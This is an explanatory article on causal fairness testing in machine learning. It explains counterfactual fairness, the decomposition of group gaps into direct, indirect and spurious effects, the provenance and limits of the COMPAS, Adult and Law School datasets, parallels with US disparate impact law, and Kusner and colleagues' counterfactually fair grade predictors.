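# What causal fairness tests on the COMPAS, Adult and Law School datasets show about discrimination

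## Causal models and the terms used to test for unfairness

Causal fairness testing is a branch of machine learning research that examines whether, and by what route, a person's race or sex influences a model's predictions about them. Researchers usually try out new methods on one of three public datasets: COMPAS, used to predict whether criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested again; Adult, used to predict income from US census records; and Law School, used to predict the grades of students at American law schools. The researchers write down assumptions about what causes what, then use them to work out what the model would have predicted for someone had that person's race or sex been different.

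### Disparity, unfair predictors and discrimination

Race and sex are *sensitive attributes*, characteristics that a decision should not depend on. A *disparity* is any difference in outcomes or predictions between groups, whatever its cause. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) uses admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, as its running example. Men's admission rate there was 14 percentage points higher than women's. This disparity could have arisen because women applied more often to departments that reject most applicants, or because admissions officers preferred men.

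Calling a predictor unfair means claiming that it fails a stated criterion, and the literature contains many criteria. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. If people of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, they pay more for a reason unrelated to accidents, even if nobody at the insurer considered race.

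*Discrimination* is an act by a person or institution that puts someone at a wrongful or unlawful disadvantage because of a sensitive attribute. Establishing it takes facts and judgements that a table of records seldom contains, such as the decision-maker's reasons and whether they were good enough. In *Fair Enough?*, Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), most of whom work at an Italian bank, call the demand for fair algorithms nearly meaningless until society has settled questions of this kind, including what counts as an objective justification. So neither a disparity nor an unfair predictor establishes discrimination, and a fair predictor does not rule it out, since a biased manager can ignore a fair score.

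### Causal graphs and structural causal models

A *causal graph* is a diagram in which arrows show which variables may influence which. As Plečko and Bareinboim point out, the strong assumptions in a graph are its missing arrows, because omitting an arrow rules out an influence, while including one only allows for it.

A *mediator* is a variable that the sensitive attribute influences and that in turn influences the outcome. A *confounder* affects the outcome and is associated with the attribute, but the attribute does not cause it. In their graph for COMPAS, Plečko and Bareinboim treat juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge as mediators of race, and age and sex as confounders. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) has a similar graph for recidivism scores, with prior criminal record as the mediator and birthplace as the confounder.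 Both graphs follow a template called the standard fairness model, which has one box each for the attribute, the confounders, the mediators and the outcome. Researchers who use it do not have to work out how the variables inside a box affect one another. In its basic form, the template assumes that no hidden common cause connects the boxes, apart from whatever links the attribute to the confounders.

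A *structural causal model* has an equation for each variable in the graph. The equation gives the variable's value in terms of the variables with arrows into it and of *background factors*, meaning everything relevant that the researcher did not observe. The model also includes a probability distribution for the background factors.

Here is an invented model. Let A be a sensitive attribute with the values 0 and 1, let W be an index of criminal history, and let u stand for everything apart from A that shapes a person's W. A court computes a risk score from A and W:

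W = 2A + u

score = A + 0.5W

Belonging to group 1 raises a person's criminal-history index, W, by 2, perhaps because police patrol that group's neighbourhoods more heavily. Group membership itself adds one point to the score, and each unit of W adds half a point.

### Computing a counterfactual

A person with A = 1 and W = 3 has a score of 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The score the same person would have had with A = 0 is a *counterfactual*. Kusner and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, compute it in three steps called abduction, action and prediction.

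1. Infer the background factors from what is known about the person. Since 3 = 2 × 1 + u, this person's u is 1.
2. Change the attribute: set A to 0 and leave u as it is.
3. Recompute everything downstream. W becomes 0 + 1 = 1, and the score becomes 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

The attribute therefore makes a difference of 2 points to this person's score.

Kusner and colleagues stress that their definition compares a person with the same person under a different attribute, never with another individual with the same record. Using the score of 1.5 from someone else in the table with A = 0 and W = 3 would therefore be a mistake. A member of group 0 with a W of 3 has a u of 3, and so differs from the first person in whatever u stands for.

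In this model A and W determine u exactly, but in most models the observed variables don't fully determine the background factors. The first step then gives a probability distribution over those factors, and the counterfactual score has a distribution too. This is why the formal definitions are stated in terms of probabilities.

### Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity

Write Ŷ for a prediction, X for a person's other recorded characteristics, and Ŷ(a) for the prediction that the person would have received had the attribute been a. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor *counterfactually fair* if, for every possible prediction y and every alternative value a′ of the attribute,

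P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Counterfactual fairness requires that, among people with attribute a and characteristics x, the chance of receiving any given prediction would be the same if their attribute had been a′. The invented score fails this test because it is 2.5 under one value of the attribute and 0.5 under the other.

Deleting A from the formula does not remove its influence, because A also affects W. A score of 0.5W gives our person 1.5, but would have given 0.5 with A = 0. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only quantities that the attribute does not cause. Here a score of 0.5u would qualify, and it gives our person 0.5 in either case. Calculating u, which equals W − 2A, requires knowing A, so hiding race from the computer would rule this score out. The red-car case has the same structure. In a linear version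 of it, an insurer that predicts accidents from car colour and race together in effect recovers the driver's aggressiveness and treats the races alike, while an insurer that uses colour alone does not. The predictors that Kusner and colleagues built for the Law School data also use inferred background factors.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes two measures that summarize results across a whole dataset: the share of people with a negative prediction who would have had a positive one if the attribute had its other value, and the share whose prediction would have switched from positive to negative.

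*Demographic parity* is an older and simpler requirement:

P(Ŷ = y | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = y | A = 1)

Each prediction must be equally common in the two groups. Checking this requires only the predictions and the group labels, not a causal model. The invented score also fails this test. If u has the same distribution in both groups, group 1 scores 2 points higher on average.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

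*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), a paper that dates from 2001, gives the formulas that most later work uses, and they can show by what route the attribute makes its difference of 2 points. Let W(a) be the value the mediator would have taken had the attribute been a, Ŷ(a, W(a′)) the prediction with the attribute set to a but the mediator left at its value under a′, and E the average over the population.

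Total effect = E[Ŷ(1)] − E[Ŷ(0)]

Direct effect = E[Ŷ(1, W(0))] − E[Ŷ(0)]

Indirect effect = E[Ŷ(0, W(1))] − E[Ŷ(0)]

The direct effect is the change that results from switching the attribute while each person's mediator stays at its value under A = 0. The indirect effect is the change that results from keeping the attribute at 0 while each person's mediator takes its value under A = 1. Pearl illustrates both with hiring. The direct effect of sex is the change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them. The indirect effect is the change in men's hiring if men had women's qualifications but employers still treated them as men.

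For our person, W(0) is 1 and W(1) is 3. Changing A from 0 to 1 while keeping W at 1 raises the score from 0.5 to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the direct effect is 1. Changing W from 1 to 3 while keeping A at 0 also raises the score from 0.5 to 1.5, so the indirect effect is 1. The two effects add up to the total effect of 2.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because the equations are linear. Suppose the court's formula also gave a criminal record more weight in group 1, with score = A + 0.5W + 0.25AW. Our person now scores 3.25, compared with 0.5 when A = 0, so the total effect is 2.75. The direct effect is 1.25 and the indirect effect, measured with A held at 0, is still 1. The remaining 0.5 arises only when A and W change together. If A is held at 1 instead, the indirect effect is 1.5 and the two effects again add up to the total. Two analysts who agree on every equation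 can therefore report different indirect effects if they hold A at different values.

An average can also hide effects that cancel out. Plečko and Bareinboim describe an invented company that favours men among its younger applicants by 20 percentage points and women among its older applicants by the same amount. Half the applicants are young, so the average direct effect of sex is zero, even though the company uses sex in every hiring decision.

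Suppose the linear score also depends on a confounder Z, an index of youth, so that score = A + 0.5W + Z. Younger defendants tend to get higher risk scores. If members of group 1 are younger on average, so that Z averages 0.5 among them and 0 in group 0, the gap between the group averages grows from 2 to 2.5. Changing a person's A does not change their age, so the counterfactual difference is still 2. The extra 0.5 is *spurious*, meaning that it is part of the gap between the groups but the attribute does not cause it.

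Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, set out a formula, which they credit to earlier work by Zhang and Bareinboim, that splits the whole gap in this way. With the signs arranged so that the parts add up, it reads:

E[Ŷ | A = 1] − E[Ŷ | A = 0] = direct + indirect + spurious

direct = E[Ŷ(1, W(0)) − Ŷ(0) | A = 0]

indirect = E[Ŷ(1) − Ŷ(1, W(0)) | A = 0]

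spurious = E[Ŷ(1) | A = 1] − E[Ŷ(1) | A = 0]

The direct part is the change in outcome for members of group 0 when their attribute changes, and the indirect part is the further change when their mediator changes too. The spurious part is the gap between the two groups when everyone's attribute is set to 1, so it must come from other differences between their members. In the example, the direct, indirect and spurious parts are 1, 1 and 0.5.

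The confounder also allows a score to meet one fairness criterion and violate the other. A score of 0.5u + Z is counterfactually fair, since A causes neither u nor Z, but it violates demographic parity because group 1 still averages half a point more. A court could subtract half a point from everyone in group 1. If the groups differ in Z only by that shift, their scores would then have identical distributions, but each member of group 1 would have scored half a point higher as a member of group 0. How much this matters in practice depends on whether attributes such as race have confounders. Kusner and colleagues expect that they generally do not, while Plečko and Bareinboim include confounders in their template.

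Many researchers consider only some causal routes objectionable. A *path-specific effect* is the effect the attribute has along chosen arrows only, while the rest of the graph behaves as if the attribute had not changed. Nabi and Shpitser's *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) defines discrimination as the presence of certain path-specific effects. Zhang, Wu and Wu's *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) counts an indirect route as discriminatory only if it runs through a "redlining" attribute, such as a ZIP code that stands in for race, and treats other indirect effects as explained. In the invented case, someone who thinks courts may properly consider criminal history will object to 1 point of the gap, while someone who accepts the same equations but thinks the history itself reflects biased policing will object to 2 points.

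### What the data can settle

We knew the equations in the example because we invented them, but a researcher with a real dataset has only the table. *Identification* means that a causal quantity can be computed from the observed data, given the assumptions.

How much can be identified depends partly on which variables the dataset includes. Plečko and Bareinboim give two models of the Berkeley admissions. In the first, men are 20 percentage points more likely to apply to science departments, science applicants are 70 points more likely to be admitted, and sex plays no part in the decision. This produces a gap of 14 points (0.2 × 0.7), all of it indirect. In the second, the university gives men a 14-point advantage and ignores department. The overall gap is the same in both models, so telling them apart requires data on each applicant's department, which makes it possible to compare men and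 women who applied to the same one.

Pearl's formula for the direct effect generalises that comparison. If no hidden factor affects more than one of the variables, and there is no confounder, then

direct effect = Σ [E(Ŷ | A = 1, W = w) − E(Ŷ | A = 0, W = w)] × P(W = w | A = 0)

where the sum runs over all values w of the mediator. One compares members of the two groups who have the same W, and then averages the differences according to how common each W is in group 0. Everything on the right-hand side is a quantity that anyone can calculate from the table. But the "if" is a large one, and for some path-specific effects even this assumption is not enough, as Pearl shows with a graph in which one mediator influences another.

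The formula also assumes that W is a mediator, and the result of the fairness test depends on that assumption. If A does not cause W, and the two are correlated only because of some shared history, then W is a confounder. The numbers in the table stay the same, but the point that we called indirect is now spurious, and the score of 0.5W, which failed the test of counterfactual fairness, passes it.

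Even if everyone agrees on the arrows, they can still disagree about the equations. Suppose that u is symmetric around zero, like a bell curve, and replace W = 2A + u with an equation in which u works in the opposite direction for group 1: W = u when A = 0, and W = 2 − u when A = 1. Both equations produce the same distribution of W in each group, and the average direct and indirect effects are still 1 each. But for our person, with A = 1 and W = 3, the new equation gives u = −1, so with A = 0 the person's W would have been −1 and the score −0.5. The attribute now makes a difference of 3 points to this person's score, compared with 2 under the original equation.

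No experiment could decide between the two equations, because nobody can observe the same person with both values of A. Kusner and colleagues say that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and that counterfactual assumptions are in general unfalsifiable even when researchers can intervene on every variable. They treat such models as provisional conjectures. The inability to test these assumptions is a bigger problem for counterfactual fairness, which is a claim about individuals, than for average effects. One response, taken in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, is to settle for a range of possible values. These methods also assume that it makes sense to imagine changing a person's race while keeping the rest of the person fixed, which some scholars dispute.

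### The resemblance to legal doctrine

American employment law distinguishes *disparate treatment* from *disparate impact*, much as causal models distinguish direct from indirect effects. Disparate treatment is treating someone worse because of race or sex. Pearl takes the idea of a direct effect from a 1996 federal appeals ruling, which asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the ...". Disparate impact arises when a practice that is neutral on its face, such as an aptitude test, shuts out one group more than another. The Supreme Court recognised it in Griggs v. Duke Power in 1971, and Congress later wrote it into statute, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. Plečko and Bareinboim match disparate impact with indirect and spurious effects, and use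 the employer's defence of business necessity to decide which causal routes are permissible.

The causal terms match the legal ones only loosely. Under U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2*, part of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer may hire by sex where sex is a genuine occupational qualification, so a direct effect can be lawful. An employer breaks the law if race was a motivating factor in a decision, even if other factors also motivated it, so a violation does not require that the outcome would have been different without race. *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (2018) adds that it is unclear whether an unintended direct effect counts as disparate treatment. In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity, not that race causes the outcome, so a gap that the causal literature calls spurious could qualify. The statute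 also forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests on the basis of race or sex. If W in the invented example were such a test, an employer who scored applicants on W − 2A to be counterfactually fair would seem to be making a forbidden adjustment.

Disparate impact is also playing a smaller role in federal enforcement. In June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on it are unconstitutional, though National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private claims. Title VII governs employment, not risk scores in criminal courts or grades in law schools. According to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), the Education Department dropped its own rule for schools in July 2026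 and now treats a policy that harms one group more than others as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional.

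## Who and what the three datasets record

Journalists compiled the COMPAS records to check a company's risk scores, computer scientists took the Adult data from a government survey to compare prediction algorithms, and an association of law schools built the Law School dataset by following students to find out how many passed the bar exam. None of the three datasets was collected to test causal methods, and none clearly records a decision by a judge, an employer or an admissions office, where one would normally look for discrimination.

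### COMPAS: defendants in Broward County

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to offend again. Its maker, Northpointe, is now called Equivant. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the tool for racial bias and released its data. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the journalists chose Broward County, Florida, because it is large and used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws.

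Most defendants who enter the county's jail answer a COMPAS questionnaire, and the software computes several scores from their answers. The sheriff's office gave ProPublica the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 with pretrial assessments and looked up their criminal records on the county clerk's website, matching people by name and date of birth. It found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

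Researchers use two versions of the resulting table. The larger has 7,214 defendants, whom ProPublica believed it had followed for at least two years, although *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found errors in the follow-up periods. The smaller has 6,172 because it omits people whose score ProPublica could not match to a criminal case from within 30 days of the assessment. Police had already arrested everyone in both versions, so the data cannot show whether race affects whom the police arrest.

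The sheriff's office recorded each defendant's race as black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or other. Sex is male or female. In the smaller version, which has 6,172 rows, 51% of defendants are black, 34% are white and 81% are men. Comparing only black and white defendants leaves 5,278 rows.

The table contains two possible outcomes. One is the COMPAS score for risk of recidivism, which runs from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The other is recidivism itself, which ProPublica defined as a new arrest within two years. It counted new offences that led to a jail booking, but not traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court date, or later charges for older crimes. By this definition, 46% of the people in the smaller version were recidivists.

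Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, say that rearrest is usually the outcome predicted, but some causal studies analyse the COMPAS scores instead. A study of the scores concerns a company's software, while a study of rearrest concerns what defendants did and how the police responded, and neither concerns the judge's decisions. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, point out that the COMPAS file does not clearly show whether a defendant was in jail or free while awaiting trial.

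ProPublica's main finding was that COMPAS's error rates differed by race. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had given medium or high scores to 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, it had given low scores to 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants. ProPublica reported that Northpointe criticised the method and defended the accuracy of its test. Some of ProPublica's own figures support Northpointe. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to have a new arrest, so these scores meant about the same thing for both groups.

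Both sets of figures can be right because the groups' overall rearrest rates differed. In ProPublica's tables, they were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Kusner and colleagues note that when groups differ in this way and predictions are imperfect, a score cannot be equally reliable for both groups and also identify the same share of each group's recidivists.

ProPublica also estimated that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences, the degree of the charge and later recidivism. Although it holds the prior record fixed, this estimate may include more than the direct effect of race, because the public file doesn't record education or whether the defendant has a job. According to ProPublica, Northpointe computes its scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill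 in from criminal records, and the formula for future crime includes both. If employment differs by race and affects the score, an analyst without that column will count its influence as a direct effect of race. The same problem affects every causal study of the scores that uses this file.

### Adult: working people in 1994

Barry Becker of the computer company Silicon Graphics extracted the Adult data, and in April 1996 he and Ronny Kohavi donated them to a public collection of machine learning datasets at the University of California, Irvine. The collection's record, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), lists the source only as the "1994 Census database". In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the data to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that the Census Bureau uses to estimate unemployment. They compared Adult's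 15 columns with more than 400 variables from the survey's annual supplement on income and work, and found exact matches for 13. Their reconstruction has 49,531 rows, compared with Adult's 48,842.

Trained interviewers collected the answers, and the Census Bureau designed the sample to represent the country. Becker then kept only people who were over 16, had an income above $100, had a survey weight above 1 and worked more than zero hours a week. The weight reflects how many people in the population a respondent represents. Le Quy and colleagues, like many researchers before them, discard the weight column, so their results describe the people in the table and not necessarily American workers in general.

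The filter on hours matters most for causal questions. It removes people who could not find a job, including those employers rejected because of race or sex, and people who left work to look after children. If sex affects whether someone works, that part of its effect on income is missing from Adult.

The Adult dataset is usually used with either 48,842 or 45,222 rows. The smaller version leaves out people with a missing value, nearly always their occupation, type of employer or country of origin. Two thirds of the rows are men. Race has five categories (white, black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Eskimo, and other), but researchers typically merge the last four into "non-white", which makes up 14% of the smaller version.

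The outcome is whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 a year, which is true of about a quarter of the rows. This threshold was well above the median income of $26,000 in 1994, and Ding and colleagues show that fairness results depend on the threshold chosen. Income here is adjusted gross income, a tax measure that includes investment returns as well as wages, so a gap between men and women in this outcome is not quite a gap in pay. The table also doesn't identify an employer or record any decision about hiring, promotion or salary. Even a correct estimate of the direct effect of sex on income in Adult would therefore not show whether anyone had treated women differently, or who had done so.

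### Law School: students who enrolled in 1991

The Law School data come from a study by the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), the association of law schools that runs the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). In the late 1980s critics of affirmative action claimed that most minority students admitted under special programmes either dropped out or failed the bar exam, the test for a licence to practise law. Nobody had national figures to confirm or refute this, and most state examiners would not release results, even to academics. In 1989 the council agreed to fund the study, which would follow one year's intake from enrolment to the bar exam.

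*LSAC National Longitudinal Bar Passage Study* (Wightman, 1998) covers students who started law school in the autumn of 1991. About 40,000 people started that autumn, and 163 of the 172 eligible schools took part in the study. A total of 29,234 new students at those schools returned a questionnaire, and 27,478 of them let the Law School Admission Council obtain their grades and exam results. By the end of the study, 24,814 had graduated, and Wightman had bar results for 23,103.

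Of the students whose results Wightman analysed, 95% eventually passed the bar exam. The eventual pass rate was 78% for black students and 97% for white students, and it was the same for men and women.

#### Applicants or students?

Everyone in the study had already enrolled. The data include no rejected applicants, nobody who turned down an offer, and no column for an admissions decision, yet many descriptions suggest otherwise. Kusner and colleagues correctly say that their table contains "law students", but then describe a school that wants to predict how well an "applicant" will do. The software package qeML titles the records *Law School Admissions Data*, although the text below the title correctly names the bar passage study as their source. The documentation for *lawschool Bayesian Network* calls them "law school admission records".

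The Law School data cover only students whom the schools had already chosen, so they cannot show whether law schools discriminated in admissions. They can show how race, sex, test scores and grades were related among those students, but these relations partly reflect how the schools chose them. Most law schools at the time had programmes to admit more minority students, and Wightman reports that students of colour started with lower LSAT scores and college grades than white students. The pattern among all applicants may have been different. A school could still apply a model trained on these students to its applicants, as Kusner and colleagues imagine, but it would have to assume that rejected applicants would have performed like enrolled students with the same scores.

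On the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, the user cestwc posted a table of 124,557 applications to 25 law schools from about 2005 to 2008. It includes each applicant's race, sex, LSAT score and college grades, along with the school's decision. According to its description, Wightman's data appear to be a different dataset.

#### The cut-down versions

Most fairness researchers use a small extract of the study, and the extracts differ in their rows, columns and outcomes.

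- Kusner and colleagues use 21,790 students and predict their average grade in the first year of law school. The other columns are race, sex, LSAT score and college grade average.
- Le Quy and colleagues have 20,798 students and predict whether they passed the bar exam. About eight students passed for every one who failed. This version also includes family income, full-time or part-time status, and a number from 1 to 6 for the type of law school.
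- fairml's *Law School Admission Council data* has 20,800 students. The usual task with this version is to predict college grades, with law school grades and the result of the bar exam among the predictors. The model therefore uses later events to predict earlier ones. Pfisterer (2022), in *law-school-admission-bianry*, simplified the outcome to whether a student's college average was above 3.

Two papers that report results on "Law School" may therefore have predicted different outcomes for different students. A version that records bar results also covers a narrower group, because it can include only people who graduated and took the exam.

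The coding of race also varies between versions. fairml's has five categories, while others have only white and non-white. The non-white category combines groups with quite different outcomes. In Wightman's figures, the eventual bar pass rate was 92% for Asian American students and 78% for black students.

Law schools grade on different scales, so Wightman rescaled each school's final grades to have the same average and spread. But this makes average students at highly selective and unselective schools look the same, so Wightman then raised or lowered every grade at a school according to its students' LSAT scores and college grades. Kusner and colleagues' model of first-year grades has no variable for which school a student attended.

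### Which columns count as mediators

Researchers decide whether to treat a column as a mediator or a confounder, because the files don't label it as either. They usually ask whether race or sex could have influenced it. The table shows common choices.

| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Usual mediators | Usual confounders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | Juvenile offences, prior offences, degree of charge | Age, sex | Risk score, or new arrest within two years |
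| Adult | Sex | Marital status, education, occupation, type of employer, weekly hours | Age, race, country of origin | Income above $50,000 |
| Law School | Race, sex | LSAT score, college grades | Often none | First-year grades, or passing the bar exam |

Some of these choices are less natural than they look. In Adult, sex has no obvious confounder, since people of every age and race are born male or female in much the same proportions. But sex and age can still be associated in a table of working people, for example if women are more likely than men to stop working at certain ages. Age may therefore be a confounder here because of the filter on working hours.

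Adult also records each person's relationship to others in the household, with values that include "husband" and "wife". For many married people, this column reveals their sex even if a researcher deletes the sex column. A researcher who computes a counterfactual in which a wife is male also has to decide whether her relationship value would change to "husband".

In the Law School models that Kusner and colleagues use, arrows run from race and sex to LSAT scores, college grades and first-year grades. No arrow runs from LSAT scores or college grades to first-year grades, so they are not strictly mediators of those grades. In one version, a student's unobserved "knowledge" also influences all three. Leaving out an arrow from LSAT scores to first-year grades is plausible, since a test score does not itself improve a student's exam answers a year later. But the score is still a mediator of any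 *prediction* that uses it. Other researchers do draw an arrow from the LSAT to first-year grades, which lets them speak of an indirect effect through the test.

Wightman produced the number for type of law school with a statistical procedure that grouped similar schools using seven measures, including size, cost, median LSAT score and the percentage of students from minorities. One of the six groups consists of eight schools where, on average, 58% of students belonged to minorities. fairml's documentation describes the number as a tier of prestige. If race seems to affect the outcome through prestige, part of the reason may be that this number contains information about race.

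A few recent methods are designed to spare researchers these decisions. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 1.5 million kinds of artificial dataset, each with a known causal structure, to remove the influence of a sensitive attribute without a causal graph. The user only has to identify that attribute. The method still relies on causal assumptions built into the artificial data, where nothing influences the sensitive attribute and it therefore has no confounders.

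### How the three became standard tests

Adult was the first of the three datasets to be used in fairness research. The earliest fairness paper that Ding and colleagues found using it dates from 2009, and that paper used the data partly because it included sensitive attributes. A widely cited 2013 paper on removing group information from data made Adult more popular, and fairness software packages later included it as a ready-made example. By 2021, Ding and colleagues had counted more than 300 fairness papers that used it.

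COMPAS became popular after ProPublica's investigation gave researchers a real and controversial case with public data. Fewer researchers use Law School, but it was the main example in the paper by Kusner and colleagues, so it is an obvious choice for comparing a new causal method with theirs.

The most careful count of datasets in fairness research is by Fabris and colleagues, who searched seven major conferences and a series of specialist workshops from 2014 to June 2021. They found 558 articles on fairness, which used more than 200 datasets. Adult appeared 118 times and COMPAS 81 times, followed by a German table of loan applicants with 35. Law School was sixth with 17. More than 100 of the datasets appeared only once. These figures cover fairness research of every kind, so they give little indication of how often causal studies use each dataset. There seems to be no comparable count for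 2025 or 2026.

Fabris and colleagues think popularity was self-reinforcing, because once well-known papers had used a dataset, later researchers had good reason to use it too, for comparison. They also credit the most popular datasets with some real advantages. The data come from actual human processes, include sensitive attributes, and show different outcomes for different groups, so a method has a disparity to work on. Researchers who use them also can't have invented the data to suit their method. These are reasons to use the datasets to compare algorithms, but Fabris and colleagues advise scepticism when researchers draw broad conclusions about the real world from experiments on them.

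## Predicting law school grades as if race and sex had been different

A law school that predicts first-year grades from college grades and LSAT scores tends to predict lower grades for any group with lower scores. In 2017 Kusner and colleagues used the Law School data to show how to build a counterfactually fair alternative. Later researchers have reused the example to test new methods and to fix weaknesses in the original.

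### The 2017 experiment

Kusner and colleagues fitted their predictors to data from 80% of the 21,790 students and measured the errors on the other 20%. For comparison, they included two predictors that were not designed to be counterfactually fair. Full used every column, including race and sex, while Unaware used only LSAT scores and college grades.

The amount of information a counterfactually fair predictor can use depends on the assumptions the researcher is willing to make, which the paper divides into three levels.

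At Level 1, the most cautious level, the researcher uses only recorded characteristics that the sensitive attributes do not influence. Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex bias all three academic measures in the Law School data, so the dataset has no characteristics they can use at this level.

At Level 2, the researcher adds an unobserved factor. Kusner and colleagues call theirs *knowledge*, or K, and suppose that it influences college grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades, as do race (R) and sex (S). With the weights relabelled, the model is:

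college grades ~ Normal(a₁ + b₁K + c₁R + d₁S, σ)

LSAT score ~ Poisson(exp(a₂ + b₂K + c₂R + d₂S))

first-year grades ~ Normal(b₃K + c₃R + d₃S, 1)

K ~ Normal(0, 1)

Normal(m, s) is a bell curve centred on m with a spread of s, and a Poisson distribution produces whole numbers, such as test scores. Because of the exponential, race and sex multiply a student's expected LSAT score, whereas they add to or subtract from the grades. The last line contains neither R nor S, so knowledge is independent of race and sex. Kusner and colleagues estimated the weights, inferred plausible values of K from each student's record, and predicted first-year grades from K alone. This predictor is called Fair K.

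At Level 3 the equations are fully deterministic:

college grades = a₁ + c₁R + d₁S + ε₁

LSAT score = a₂ + c₂R + d₂S + ε₂

first-year grades = a₃ + c₃R + d₃S + ε₃

Each ε is a *residual*, the part of a grade or score left after subtracting the value the equation predicts based on race and sex. The residuals may be correlated with one another, since students who do well in college often do well on the LSAT too, but they must be independent of race and sex. A predictor called Fair Add uses ε₁ and ε₂ to predict first-year grades.

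| Predictor | What it uses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT score, college grades, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT score, college grades | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Residuals of LSAT score and college grades | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The error is the root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of a miss and gives extra weight to large misses. Fair Add's error is about 5% larger than Full's, and Fair K's is about 6% larger. Kusner and colleagues say Fair Add has a smaller error than Fair K because its stronger assumptions let it extract more information from each record.

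A 5% loss of accuracy sounds cheap, but the table has no row for a predictor that gives every student the same grade. Such a predictor would be counterfactually fair too, and without its error it is hard to tell how much the fair predictors have learned about individual students. (Kusner and colleagues also describe all four predictors as logistic regressions. That method predicts categories, so for a numerical grade they presumably used linear regression.)

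### Judging students against their own group

An invented example shows what a residual predictor does. Suppose two groups of students take an entrance test marked out of 50. Group 0 averages 3.3 for college grades and 38 on the test, while group 1 averages 2.9 and 30. A student in group 1 has a college average of 3.2 and a test score of 34.

With one attribute and two groups, the equations predict the group's average for each member. The student's residuals are therefore ε₁ = 3.2 − 2.9 = 0.3 and ε₂ = 34 − 30 = 4. If the fitted predictor adds 0.5 per point of ε₁ and 0.05 per point of ε₂ to the overall average first-year grade, the student's predicted grade is 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35 above that average.

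If the student had belonged to group 0, the model implies a college average of 3.6 and a test score of 42. The residuals would still be 0.3 and 4, and the prediction would still be 0.35 above average, so the predictor is counterfactually fair according to the model. But a real member of group 0 with the first student's actual record of 3.2 and 34 has residuals of −0.1 and −4, and a prediction 0.25 below average. The two students have identical records but get different predictions because the predictor compares each of them with their own group. In the actual experiment, it compares each student's record with the level that the equations predict for students of the same race and sex.

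Residuals from a regression of this kind average zero within each group, so the average prediction is the same in both groups, as demographic parity would also require. The subtraction is the same whatever caused the original gap, whether the LSAT was biased, the group had attended worse schools, or law schools had applied different admission standards.

It also means that the forecast is wrong by design about the grades students will get. If group 1 earns lower first-year grades on average, our student will probably finish less than 0.35 above the overall average. An admissions office might accept that on the grounds that the shortfall is not the student's fault, but a school using the forecast to find students who need tutoring would miss some of them. Kusner and colleagues concede that a bank might similarly find it unfair to have to lend at rates that don't match borrowers' chances of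 success.

### The fairness check

Kusner and colleagues tested the two ordinary predictors for unfairness by assuming that the Level 2 model was true. They fitted it to the data and used it to generate grades and scores for students, once with their actual race and sex and once with a different race or sex. Then they plotted the distribution of predicted first-year grades in each case. If a predictor is fair, the two curves should coincide.

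The Full predictor's curves diverged whenever race changed, and the Unaware predictor's curves diverged less. When only sex changed, both predictors looked fair, because changing a student's sex in the fitted model barely changes their college grades or LSAT score. The estimated weights for college grades were 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, and those for the LSAT were 1.1 for both.

The check did not cover Fair K or Fair Add. Fair K would have passed automatically, because its predictions use nothing that race or sex influences in the model. More importantly, this kind of check cannot show that the model is wrong. If part of the racial gap in LSAT scores came from a confounder that the model omits, the simulation would still attribute the whole gap to race, and the curves for Full and Unaware would not change.

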